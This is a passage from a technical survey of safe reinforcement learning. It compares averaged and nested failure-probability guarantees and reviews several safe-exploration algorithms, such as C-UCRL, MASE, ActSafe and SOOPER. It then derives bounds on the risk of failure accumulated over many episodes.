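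The algorithm uses the theorem twice. It first computes the return policy with the best guaranteed chance of getting home from each state. It then searches for the exploration policy that is expected to gain the most information, provided that the guaranteed chance of getting home at recall, minus the penalties for the outbound trip, is at least the required level. Both are standard optimization problems. On a map of 5,000 squares, planning took about 5.9 seconds per step at a required level of 0.98, versus 1.6 seconds without a safety constraint.

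### Exploring Mars at level 0.98

The main experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. Its prior came from satellite height data, and it measured nearby terrain more precisely as it drove. Moldovan and Abbeel scored each run by the reduction in entropy, or how much the rover's uncertainty about the map had fallen.

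| Required level | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so the rover learned more than twice as much under even the strictest of these constraints. A level of 1.0 was impossible. When the researchers imposed the 0.98 constraint on the mean model without the penalty, the rover did as badly as with no constraint, so the third counterexample matters in practice too.

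The experiment measured how much the rover learned in one area, not how often it became unable to return, so it does not test the 98% figure. The algorithm also replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as the new home. The 98% guarantee therefore applies to returning to the position where each plan begins, which may be far from where the rover first started. A guarantee about one plan also does not bound the risk of getting stuck at some point during 15,000 steps.

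### When one number is enough

The averaged risk is the failure probability that matters for a single decision under a prior that everyone accepts. Suppose an operator will fly an aircraft once and must choose between two controllers. Controller X has a 1% risk under every model. Controller Y has no risk under models with 90% of the prior probability and a 5% risk under the rest, so its averaged risk is 0.5%. A nested limit of ε = 1% and δ = 5% rejects Y, because Y has a 10% chance of exceeding ε, and accepts X, even though the operator is twice as likely to lose the aircraft with X.

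Risk aversion does not change this preference. If the only outcomes are a safe flight and a lost aircraft, a controller's expected utility under any utility function depends only on its averaged failure probability. The same is true of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. If the averaged failure probability is η, failures make up a fraction η/α of those cases, up to a maximum of 1, so CVaR only rescales the averaged risk.

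Each kind of guarantee also implies a bound of the other kind. If the belief gives a probability of at most δ to models where the risk exceeds ε, the averaged risk is at most δ + ε. Conversely, if the averaged risk is η, Markov's inequality implies that the belief gives a probability of at most η/ε to models where the risk exceeds ε. An averaged risk of 0.05% is therefore enough for 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1%. Here δ is a probability under the belief, not over repeated data sets.

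### What the average leaves out

The averaged risk is less useful for a system that will run again or can be tested first. These three beliefs all give an averaged risk of 2% for the next episode.

| Belief about the trajectory risk | After one failure | After 50 safe episodes | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| certainly 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% with probability 0.2, otherwise zero | 10% | 0.013% | 10% |
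| 100% with probability 0.02, otherwise zero | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The second and third columns give the averaged risk of the next episode. The first belief describes a system like machine B and the third describes one like machine A, so a single cheap test would settle the question only for the third. After a failure, an engineer with the first belief might reasonably continue, but one with the third has to stop.

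More data can leave the averaged probability unchanged while making it much better founded. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses a coin of unknown bias as its example of model uncertainty. Someone who considers every bias equally likely gives the next flip a 50% chance of heads. After 100 heads and 100 tails, that probability is still 50%, but the standard deviation of their belief about the bias has fallen from 0.29 to 0.035.

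Averages over several episodes have the same weakness. *Cautious Bayesian MPC* (2020) bounds the expected number of unsafe learning episodes and shows that their share of all episodes shrinks. But an expected five unsafe episodes could mean about five for every robot, or 500 for one robot in 100 and none for the others.

The averaged risk also depends directly on the prior. In the third row of the table, an expert who gives the defect a probability of 0.1% instead of 2% gets an averaged risk of 0.1%. Before the first test, there are no data to settle the disagreement.

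A designer can keep the belief and report a bound that reflects its spread as well as its average. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) approximates the mean and variance of the risk under the belief and applies Cantelli's inequality. Under this inequality, the probability that a quantity exceeds its mean by at least k standard deviations is at most 1/(1 + k²). For 95% confidence, k is 4.36, which gives a bound of 2% for the first belief in the table and 19% for the second, whose standard deviation is 4%. The 19% bound is well above the worst model's 10%, but it does show that the second belief is less certain.

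Belzner and Wirsing (2020), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, specify both a required success probability and a required confidence that the policy meets it. In one experiment, an agent had to follow a moving particle without too many collisions, with a success probability of at least 85% and a confidence of 98%. They start from a uniform prior over the success probability and update it after every episode. If 860 of 1,000 episodes were successful, the averaged success probability would be 85.9%, above the requirement, but the confidence that the true value is at least 85% would be only about 80%.

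The 98% is again an average over the prior. Because the test checks after every episode and stops once it reaches the required confidence, a policy just below 85% can pass far more than 2% of the time. Belzner and Wirsing also say that the method does not ensure safety during learning and may still produce policies that violate the specification in the particle task.

### Merging or separating the two in learning algorithms

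Many algorithms for larger problems train several neural networks on the same task, then treat differences between the networks' predictions as epistemic uncertainty and the spread each network predicts as aleatoric uncertainty. Researchers disagree about how to use the two estimates.

Malekzadeh and colleagues criticize methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty (about the model) and aleatoric uncertainty (from chance) separately and add them in a weighted sum. They argue that this underestimates the effect of epistemic uncertainty and leads to excessive risk-taking. Their algorithm learns one distribution of returns (total rewards) whose parameters reflect the uncertainty about the model, and picks the action with the highest mean minus variance. In two Atari games and a driving simulator, with 10 runs each, it earned more reward than three alternatives, which used only epistemic uncertainty,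 only aleatoric uncertainty or a sum of both. They report rewards but not accidents, and do not prove a limit on the probability of failure.

Adding model uncertainty and chance is correct for the variance of the return. By the law of total variance, that variance equals the average variance within each model plus the variance of the models' mean returns. The sum is wrong when the two terms are weighted unequally or when the designer cares about something other than variance, such as rare crashes.

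*SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a composite risk, which applies a risk measure such as CVaR to the chance within each model, then applies another to the results across the belief. The paper proves that its additive form is the special case in which the second step is a plain average. For the second belief in the table, a plain average gives a risk of 2%, but averaging over only the worst quarter of the belief gives 8%. If the risk is known to be 2%, both calculations give 2%.

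In a simulated highway test with ten other vehicles and 20 runs per method, the composite version averaged 341 crashes, compared with 646 for the additive version and 617 for a version that ignored risk. A different algorithm that adds variances averaged 1,061. The composite measure clearly reduced crashes in this test, while adding the two risks did not visibly help. However, the theorems describe properties of the risk measure and do not bound the number of crashes.

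*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) claims that averaging a risk-averse utility over the belief accounts only for chance within the models. This seems too strong, because if two equally likely models have certain returns of 0 and 10, neither involves chance, yet a risk-averse utility still rates the mixture below a certain return of 5. Rigter and colleagues prove a related result for CVaR. Optimizing the worst fraction α of the merged returns is equivalent to planning against an adversary who can multiply the probability of any combination of model and trajectory by up to 1/α. For α = 0.03, that is a factor of about 33, which the adversary can use to make worse models, worse luck or both more likely. Merging therefore protects against both model uncertainty and chance, but does not distinguish between them.

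A learner that explores has a reason to distinguish model (epistemic) uncertainty from chance (aleatoric uncertainty), because only epistemic uncertainty is worth investigating. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) gives its planner a bonus for epistemic uncertainty and a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty. In one test, an agent had to cross lava by one of three bridges, and sudden gusts of wind could blow it off the shortest one. A planner that only averaged the predicted cost succeeded in 58% of 50 runs. With the same learned model and the penalty added, the success rate reached 96%, though a very large penalty made the agent so cautious that it moved very slowly. With two failures in 50 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12% at 95% confidence.

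The bonus attracts the agent to the places it knows least about, which is risky when those places may be dangerous. For hard safety limits, Vlastelica and colleagues therefore combine model uncertainty and chance into one predicted probability of entering a forbidden region, and their planner penalizes any step at which this probability is too high. They compute the probability from a Gaussian approximation and do not prove that the real system stays within the limit.

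A learner that cannot collect more data has less reason to separate model uncertainty from chance. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) trains a policy from a fixed data set and uses a single risk measure to penalize both unfamiliar actions and inherently risky ones. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) also works from a fixed data set but keeps the two separate, with an outer risk measure over the belief and an inner loss function for chance.

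Recent papers take different approaches. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), which concerns autonomous driving, estimates model uncertainty and chance separately and uses their total to adjust the slack in its safety constraints. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) replaces the average over models with a quantile of the current belief, so the planner's caution about the model changes as data arrive.

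In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace the average for safety with a requirement that the constraints hold in every one of a finite set of sampled models. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the learner stays safe throughout learning with high probability. A small set can miss a rare but dangerous model. If such models have a total probability of 2% under the belief, ten independent samples miss all of them 82% of the time, and it takes about 150 to include at least one with 95% probability.

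## Keeping the guarantee while the data are being collected

The 1,000 trial steps used to estimate the slip rate in the corridor included 20 falls, and Lu and Yi's Bellman distributional certificates do not cover falls like these. A robot that learns in the real corridor needs a guarantee for every policy it runs while learning, including the first, which it has to choose without any data.

### What safe data collection requires

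A guarantee that holds during learning needs three things:

1. An initial policy that the designer knows to be safe before the run starts.
2. A confidence set for everything the learner does not know. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set must contain the truth in every episode.
3. A risk bound for each policy the learner runs. Before episode n, the learner checks that its chosen policy π_n meets the limit ε under every model in the current set.

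If the confidence event holds, the true model is always among those the learner has checked. Therefore

P( R(π_n) ≤ ε for every episode n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

As in SafeOpt, δ applies once to the whole run. The risk ε applies anew in each episode, so failures can still accumulate over a long run.

If no other policy passes the check, the learner has to keep running the initial one. Whether it can ever try another depends on how far the initial policy's risk is below the limit. Suppose a robot knows a route with a trajectory risk of 0.2%, the limit is 1%, and there is a shortcut it has never tried. With no data on the shortcut, the robot has to allow for it failing every time. It can still take the shortcut in a randomly chosen 0.8% of episodes, because 99.2% × 0.2% + 0.8% × 100% = 0.998%. Ten safe trips, which would take about 1,250 episodes, lower the 95% upper confidence bound on the shortcut's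 risk to 26%. The robot can then take the shortcut in 3.1% of episodes. These figures leave out the correction for repeated checking. If the known route had a risk of exactly 1%, the robot could never try the shortcut.

The margin between a policy's cost and the limit matters in the theory too. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues note that earlier algorithms could exceed their constraints by a total of order √K over K episodes, and study how a known, strictly safe policy can reduce this. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a case where even the initial policy's cost is unknown. The learner runs only that policy until the learner's upper estimate of the cost is at most halfway between the true cost and the limit. The number of episodes this takes grows with the inverse square of the margin,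 so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number.

Assumptions such as Lipschitz continuity speed up exploration, because data from the known route then also bound how risky similar routes can be. But a safe learner often collects little data near the borders of safe regions, where it needs them most. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) points out that safe policies tend to avoid these borders, so a learned probability of safety is likely to be less accurate there. To correct this, it uses an exploratory policy that deliberately visits less safe states.

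### Learning the costs when the transitions are known

Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, consider a rover with known transition probabilities and an unknown level of hazard at each place. Their algorithm, C-UCRL, must keep the long-run average cost per step below a limit. It estimates the reward and cost of each state-action pair from noisy observations and adds a margin to both, making the reward estimates optimistic and the cost estimates pessimistic. A linear program then finds the best policy under these values.

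For a pair that the learner has visited N times, the margin is

√( ln( |S||A|(m + 1)π²t³ / (3δ) ) / (2N) ),

where |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs, m is the number of cost constraints and t is the time at which the current episode began. The factor t³ makes the confidence set valid at every episode. One power of t covers all possible values of N, which the learner's own choices determine. The other two make the failure probabilities of all the episodes add up to at most δ, as in the bandit lemma of Amani and colleagues. With 10 states, 2 actions, one constraint and δ = 0.05, the margin after 1,000 steps and 100 visits is 0.38. A single 95% Hoeffding interval, valid for one pair and a number of visits fixed in advance, would have a margin of 0.14.

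Episode k starts with h steps of a safe baseline policy, followed by (k − 1)h steps of the new policy, so the baseline accounts for 20% of all steps in the first 9 episodes and 2% in the first 99. At the start, the upper bound on every cost is 1, the largest possible value, so no policy passes if the cost limit is below 1. Zheng and Ratliff suggest running the baseline until some policy passes, but they leave proving that one will to future work.

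Under C-UCRL's safety theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner runs has a long-run average cost within the limit. This average describes what would happen if the policy ran forever, but C-UCRL runs each policy for a limited time. Limiting the average also protects only weakly against single accidents, because even a small risk per step adds up over a long drive.

### Safety at every step

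In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state and control input stays within its limits throughout the whole operation. They reject limits on expected cost because such limits permit arbitrarily large and frequent violations.

A model predictive controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. In this version, the controller starts from an approximate model of the system and uses a Gaussian process to learn the model's error, which is a fixed unknown function. It uses the confidence intervals to compute an ellipsoid for each future step that contains every state the system might be in. A plan is acceptable only if all the ellipsoids lie within the limits and the last one lies inside a known safe region, where a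 backup controller can take over. If the controller finds no acceptable plan at the next step, it can carry out the rest of the previous one and then switch to the backup, so a safe action is always available as long as the confidence event holds.

The controller also makes a second plan for good performance, which shares only its first action with the safety plan. In tests on a simulated inverted pendulum and a cart-pole system, the safety plan was important for avoiding crashes, and the performance plan was important for solving the task.

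The guarantee assumes deterministic transitions. The ellipsoids account for model uncertainty, but a random gust of wind could push the system out of them even if the confidence event holds.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) allows random transitions. Its algorithm, MASE, must keep an unknown safety cost g(s, a) at or below a threshold at every step. The learner has an estimate μ of this cost and an error bound Γ that holds for all states and actions with probability at least 1 − δ. MASE permits an action if μ + Γ is at most the threshold. The threshold may change over time, so it can also represent what remains of a budget. With a total budget of 3 and no discounting, a learner that has already used 2 has a threshold of 1 at the next step.

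A random transition can take the learner to a state where no action passes the safety check. LSVI-NEW avoids such states in advance, but it has to know every possible next state to do so. MASE instead uses an emergency stop, which is assumed to return the learner to the start from any state with probability one. It also subtracts a penalty from the reward for the action that led to the stop. The penalty is inversely proportional to the remaining uncertainty, so an early stop, which may have been unnecessary, is penalized less than a later one. In tests on grid worlds and Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, MASE violated no constraint, even during training.

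Because the emergency stop deals with bad luck, δ only has to cover errors in the estimated safety cost. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call the assumption that such a stop is available restrictive, since it can in effect stop time in any state. A slow vehicle may come close to this by braking, but a robot that has already slipped over the edge cannot. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that stops may require expensive human help, and suggest that the robot could learn to return to the start by itself.

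### Expected cost when the dynamics are unknown

The three newest methods share a model in which the next state is

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + w_t.

The function f is fixed and unknown, and w_t is fresh Gaussian noise at each step. Confidence sets built from a Gaussian process cover the uncertainty about f, and the expected cost J averages over the noise. All three aim at a nested guarantee of the form

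P( J(π_n) ≤ d for every episode n ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where d is the cost limit. They also need a known bound on the norm of f, the assumption that proved so hard to justify for SafeOpt.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of safe policies. In the first phase, the learner runs the safe policy whose trajectories pass through the states and actions it knows least about, and in the second it maximizes reward. The theoretical version admits a new policy if it is close enough to one already known to be safe, much as SafeOpt does with actions. The distance it uses is extremely conservative. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the cost per step is at most 1, both Lipschitz constants are 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the actions of two policies always differ by 0.001, the distance between the policies is about 100, which is the largest total cost an episode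 can have. The actions can differ by only 0.00001 if the distance is to be about 1. The practical version drops this distance and requires the expected cost to stay within d for every plausible model, using an approximation of the worst case among those models.

In pendulum and cart-pole simulations with Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the average model did incur safety costs, although it later earned more reward. For tasks where the agent sees only camera images, ActSafe used an ensemble of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process and had a warm-up of 200,000 steps during which violations did not count. After the warm-up, it violated the constraint much less than the alternatives did, over 10 runs per Safety Gym task. The warm-up is realistic if the agent can practise under supervision, but the theorem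 does not cover it, and applies to the ensemble only if the ensemble's error bounds are right.

*Sampling-Based Safe RL*, by Vignola and colleagues, tests a policy on M models drawn at random from the Gaussian process. The policy must meet a tightened cost limit in each model. As data arrive, the algorithm clips each model to the current confidence bounds, so the test becomes less strict over time.

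Their safety theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ covers the confidence bounds, and the other covers the chance that none of the samples is within a distance ζ of the true function everywhere. To keep the second chance below δ, the theorem needs

M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − exp( −k(B²/2 + φ(ζ)) ) ),

where k is the number of state variables, B is the norm bound and exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a random function with mean zero stays within ζ of zero. For B = 2, φ(ζ) = 3 and δ = 0.05, this is about 66,000 samples with two state variables and 1.5 billion with four. A realistic ζ would require even more. With 100 steps, costs up to 1, four state variables, noise of 0.1 and an initial policy whose expected cost is 1 below the limit, ζ has to be less than 0.000005. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as a worst case and find that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

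Exploration is a constraint here instead of a separate phase. The learner maximizes reward, but the total uncertainty over the states and actions each policy visits must reach a set minimum. Learning stops when no safe policy meets this requirement. The final policy is then nearly the best of those the learner can reach from its initial policies through a continuous series of safe policies. Like SafeOpt, the method may miss a better safe policy if every path to it passes through unsafe ones.

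In pendulum and cart-pole simulations, the method met the cost limit at every iteration in all five runs, while a version that used only the average model violated it in both tasks. The researchers also trained a radio-controlled car to drive around a stack of tyres, with the energy lost in collisions as the cost. The car started from a policy learned from recorded drives. In three runs, it improved its reward and stayed within the limit, with lower costs than the version that used averaged costs. Five runs without a violation can't rule out a failure rate as high as 45% per run at 95% confidence, so the evidence for the stated confidence level is mainly the proof.

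SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, starts from a conservative prior policy, which may come from a simulator or recorded data. During an episode, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes its proposed action and then follows the prior policy. If the sum is below the limit d, the learner takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over. With d = 5 and a cost so far of 2, the learner would take the action if the estimated future cost were 2.7, but not if it were 3.2.

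According to the theorem, this rule keeps the expected discounted cost within d in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The rule as stated seems too weak to guarantee this when transitions are random. In the corridor with two lanes, suppose the prior policy follows the wall without risk, the first slip has a cost of 1, and d = 0.05. Ignoring discounting, a robot that has not yet slipped has incurred no cost, and one more step along the edge adds an expected cost of 0.02. The rule permits this at each of the 20 steps, so the expected cost reaches 0.332. It exceeds d because the rule counts only the costs that occur, and not the risks the robot has already taken. Counting 0.02 for each step along the edge, whether or not the robot slips, would keep the expected cost within d and allow two such steps.

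SOOPER plans with simulated episodes that end as soon as the prior policy would take over, which teaches the learner to avoid situations where it would need that policy. On two sets of simulated benchmark tasks, SOOPER was safer and performed better than other safe exploration algorithms. Wendl and colleagues also ran it on real hardware.

The table compares the six guarantees.

| Work | Transitions | What δ covers | Quantity the limit applies to | Protection at the start |
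|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Ratliff | random, known | errors in rewards and costs, over all episodes | long-run average expected cost | safe baseline policy |
| Koller and colleagues | deterministic, partly unknown | errors in the model, over all time steps | safety at every step | backup controller and safe region |
| Wachi and colleagues (MASE) | random, may be unknown | errors in the safety cost | safety at every step | emergency stop |
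| As and colleagues (ActSafe) | random, unknown | errors in the dynamics, over all episodes | expected total cost of an episode | set of safe policies |
| Vignola and colleagues | random, unknown | errors in the dynamics; a second δ for having no accurate sample | expected total cost of an episode | policy that is safe by a margin |
| Wendl and colleagues (SOOPER) | random, unknown | errors in the dynamics, over all episodes | expected discounted cost | safe prior policy |

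### From expected cost to trajectory risk

The guarantees of Koller and colleagues and of MASE need no conversion to cover the whole run. If the confidence event holds, no step violates the limit, so the probability of any violation in the run is at most δ. A limit on expected cost implies a limit on trajectory risk only if the designer chooses the cost for that purpose.

Suppose the cost is 1 at the first failure in an episode and 0 at every other step. The total cost is then 1 if the episode contains a failure and 0 if it does not, so without discounting

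expected cost = P(failure).

Setting d = ε turns a guarantee on expected cost into a nested guarantee on trajectory risk. Counting only the first failure requires a failure flag in the state. Without one, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to every unsafe step, which is safe but stricter than necessary.

The assumptions of the theorem may not allow a cost that jumps from 0 to 1. Vignola and colleagues need only a bounded cost for their safety theorem, but ActSafe and SOOPER require a Lipschitz cost. The designer can replace the jump with a slope, for example

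cost = max( 0, 1 − 10 × distance to the unsafe region in metres ).

This cost is 1 inside the unsafe region and falls to 0 at 10 centimetres from it. It is never lower than the original cost, so the bound on failures remains valid. But a robot that spends 20 steps 5 centimetres from the region has a total cost of 10 without failing, so a limit of 0.01 would keep it well away from the edge.

Discounting weakens the conversion, since a limit d on the discounted cost implies only

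P(failure by step H) ≤ d / γᴴ.

For γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, γᴴ is 0.366, so limiting trajectory risk to 5% requires d = 1.8%. A constraint on the long-run average, as in C-UCRL, gives no useful limit for a single episode.

For other nonnegative costs, the expected value gives only Markov's inequality. If C is the total cost of an episode and b is any positive level, then

P(C ≥ b) ≤ d / b.

An expected cost of 1 therefore allows a cost of 10 or more in up to 10% of episodes. The bound is tight, since a policy with a cost of 10 in one episode out of ten and zero in the rest has an expected cost of exactly 1. To reduce the chance of a cost of 10 or more to 1%, the designer has to set d = 0.1. If each collision has a cost of 1, a limit of d = 1 permits a collision in every episode.

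### Limiting trajectory risk directly

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) directly limits trajectory risk during learning. In this paper, a policy is p-safe if its probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching the goal is at most p, so p corresponds to ε. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this undiscounted requirement from the discounted costs used in related methods.

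The key step is to write the risk as an expected sum,

P(unsafe before goal) = E[ Σ κ(s_t, a_t) ],

where κ(s, a) is the probability that the next state is unsafe, and the sum stops when the learner first reaches an unsafe state or the goal. Like the sum of first-violation probabilities in the corridor, this equals the exact risk. Since the risk is now an expected cost, a linear program can find the best policy if the transition probabilities are known.

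During learning, both the transitions and the costs κ are unknown. According to Mazumdar and colleagues, if the observed frequencies are simply used instead, the linear program may have no solution, its solution may be unsafe under the true probabilities, and it explores too little. Their algorithms choose policies optimistically with respect to the objective and rely on a safe baseline policy. This guarantees that the policies remain p-safe throughout learning, with a probability that the designer can set as close to 1 as desired. The second algorithm also rewards randomness in the choice of actions, which makes performance vary less between episodes.

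The guarantee assumes:

- a finite number of states and actions, and the same start state in every episode;
- that every policy eventually reaches the goal;
- an upper limit T_max on the length of an episode;
- an action in every state near the unsafe region whose probability of leading to an unsafe state is at most p/T_max.

The last assumption provides the baseline, because by the union bound a policy that takes these actions has a trajectory risk of at most p. An earlier version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024), required actions with no risk. If the designer knows which states can lead directly to an unsafe one, the learner can use the baseline only in those states and explore freely everywhere else.

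Mazumdar and colleagues derive the limit T_max from the assumption that every policy eventually reaches the goal, but the assumption does not imply such a limit. A robot that gets through a door with probability 0.5 at each attempt will get through eventually, yet no fixed number of attempts is always enough. A designer can instead impose a time limit or use the average episode length. If every baseline action has a risk of at most h, the expected sum of the risks over an episode is at most h times the expected number of steps. With an average of 20 steps, h = 0.25% gives a trajectory risk of at most 5%, however long some episodes last.

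The 2024 version ends an episode at the first unsafe state, whereas the 2026 version lets the robot recover and continue. This seems to create a problem in the linear program. Suppose a shortcut at A has a 5% chance of taking the robot through an unsafe area, and the robot reaches B either way. At B, it can take a slow action without risk or a fast one with a 50% chance of entering another unsafe area. With p = 5%, the program can choose the shortcut, then the slow action in the 95% of episodes that are still safe and the fast action in the rest. But the published formula turns this solution into a policy that depends only on the current state. That policy takes the fast action in 5% of all visits to B, including visits in episodes that are still safe, and its risk is

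5% + 95% × 5% × 50% = 7.4%.

Adding a failure flag to the state, as Schmid and colleagues do for known transitions, would let the policy treat the two kinds of visit differently and keep the risk at 5%.

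## Adding up the risk over many episodes and testing the claim

A nested guarantee limits the trajectory risk of each policy, but an operator also needs to know how likely the robot is to get through a whole series of episodes without a failure. Suppose the learner runs K episodes. The confidence event covers all of them and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as the learner's confidence set is right, the next episode has a risk of at most ε, given everything that happened before it. Then

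P(at least one failure in K episodes) ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴷ.

For δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and K = 100, the bound is 0.05 + 0.634 = 68.4%. With 95% confidence and 99% safe episodes, about two in three runs may therefore include at least one failure.

### Proving the bound

A proof cannot assume that the confidence event holds and then multiply the safety probabilities of the K episodes, because the confidence event also depends on data from later episodes. Suppose every episode has a risk of exactly ε = 1%, and the confidence event does not hold in 5% of runs, all of which had a safe first episode. In the other 95% of runs, the first episode is unsafe with probability 0.01/0.95 ≈ 1.05%, which is more than ε.

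Comparing the real learner with an imaginary one avoids this problem. Both face the same randomness and make the same choices until the confidence set first excludes the truth. The imaginary learner then switches to a known safe policy with a risk of at most ε. A real learner cannot do this, because it cannot tell when its set is wrong. The proof only requires the switch to depend on the past, which it does because data from earlier episodes determine the set for the next one.

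1. Every episode of the imaginary learner has a risk of at most ε given the past. Before the switch this is because the set is right, and afterwards because the policy is known to be safe.
2. The probability that its first n episodes are all safe is therefore at least 1 − ε times the probability that the first n − 1 are. Repeating this K times gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᴷ for no failure at all.
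3. If the confidence event holds, the switch never happens and the two learners have identical runs. The real learner can therefore fail only if the imaginary one fails or the confidence event does not hold. Adding the two probabilities gives the bound.

This bound is nearly tight. Suppose the confidence set can go wrong only immediately before the last episode, only in runs with no earlier failure, and that a failure is then certain. The probability of at least one failure is then 68.35%, just below the bound of 68.40%. A slightly better bound holds if the designer collects all the data before the first episode, as with a certificate from a fixed data set. The safety probabilities then multiply, which gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 65.2%.

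The phrase "given the past" also matters, because a risk limit that holds only on average over runs supports no better bound than K × ε. For example, if each episode fails in 1% of runs, but a different 1% each time, every run has a failure within 100 episodes.

### Dividing the failure budget

The table gives the bound for δ = 0.05.

| ε | 10 episodes | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
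| 0.01 | 14.6% | 68.4% | over 100% |
| 0.001 | 6.0% | 14.5% | 68.2% |
| 0.00005 | 5.05% | 5.5% | 9.9% |

A designer can also start from the total. If the probability of any failure must stay below b, each episode may have a risk of at most

ε = 1 − (1 − b + δ)^(1/K) ≈ (b − δ)/K.

For b = 10%, δ = 5% and K = 1,000, this is about 0.00005, or one failure in 20,000 episodes.

A smaller δ leaves more of the budget for ε, often with only slightly wider confidence intervals. In the dial example, reducing δ from 5% to 1% raises the multiplier from 4.89 to 5.34, which makes the intervals 9% wider, and raises the permitted ε from 0.000051 to 0.000094. Reducing δ further to 0.1% raises the multiplier to 5.90 but ε only to 0.000104. These figures leave out the chance that a model assumption is wrong, which must also fit within the budget.

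The best split also depends on what happens after a failure. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and K = 100, the expected number of failures is at most K(δ + ε) = 6. Chance accounts for at most one, and the other five come from the possibility that a wrong confidence set makes the robot fail in every episode. If the first failure ends the project, reducing ε matters most in this example. If the operator replaces the robot and continues with the same learner, reducing δ could prevent more failures.

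### When each episode has its own confidence level

The bound contains δ only once because a single confidence event covers every episode. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for an agent that, like SafeMDP, moves only within the set of states it has certified. Chance then adds no risk, so ε = 0 and the bound is δ for any number of episodes.

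Some learners instead compute a new 95% confidence set for each episode, without a joint guarantee. If the set for episode n is wrong with probability at most δₙ, the designer has to replace δ with the sum of all the δₙ. As with the step-wise criterion for bandits, a 5% limit on each of 100 sets gives no useful limit on the probability that at least one set is wrong.

To keep the total at 5%, the designer can give each of the 100 sets a failure probability of 0.05%. The number of samples typically grows with ln(1/δₙ), which rises from 3.0 to 7.6 as δₙ falls from 5% to 0.05%. If the number of episodes is not known in advance, the designer can use failure probabilities that shrink as 6δ/(π²n²), as in the Bayesian bandit guarantee.

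The same addition applies to phases of learning. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the learner first estimates its safety margin and then explores. Each phase may fail with probability δ/2, so the total probability of failure is at most δ. The guarantee for the second phase holds for any successful outcome of the first, so the learner can use its estimate to decide how to explore.

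### From one step to many

Risk also accumulates over the steps within an episode. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) study a system subject to disturbances, such as gusts of wind. The designer knows how each disturbance changes the state but not how likely it is, and has only M independent samples of disturbances.

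The method looks for a barrier function h, which is positive in part of the safe region and never positive outside it. The states where h is positive form the certified set. If the value of h at the next state is always at least a fixed fraction of its current value (99% in the experiments), a system that starts in the certified set can never leave it. The method finds an h that meets this condition for all M sampled disturbances. A new disturbance may still break it, so let q be the largest allowed probability of leaving the certified set in one step. (The paper uses ε for this, but here ε is the risk of a whole trajectory.)

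A pointwise guarantee holds for each state separately:

for every state x, P_data( one-step risk from x ≤ q ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A uniform guarantee holds for all certified states with the same data:

P_data( one-step risk from x ≤ q for every certified x ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Only a uniform guarantee extends directly to several steps. Suppose a corridor has 20 positions, and every data set gives a wrong bound at exactly one of them, with each position equally likely. The bound at any given position is right with probability 95%, so a pointwise guarantee holds with δ = 5%. But a robot that walks the whole corridor will always reach the position where the bound is wrong. A similar problem arises when a designer takes a bound that holds for a fixed function and applies it to a function chosen using the data. Wu, Wagner and colleagues note that some earlier work on barrier functions does this without enough justification.

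To obtain a uniform guarantee, they count a disturbance as bad if it breaks the condition at any state in the safe region. If h is linear in its m parameters, a known theorem limits the probability of a bad disturbance to q, with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

M ≥ (2/q) · ( ln(1/δ) + m ).

With 15 parameters, q = 1% and δ = 0.1%, this requires 4,382 samples. The paper's pointwise theorem also covers functions that are not linear in their parameters, but it would require 66,353 samples for functions whose complexity (VC dimension) is also 15.

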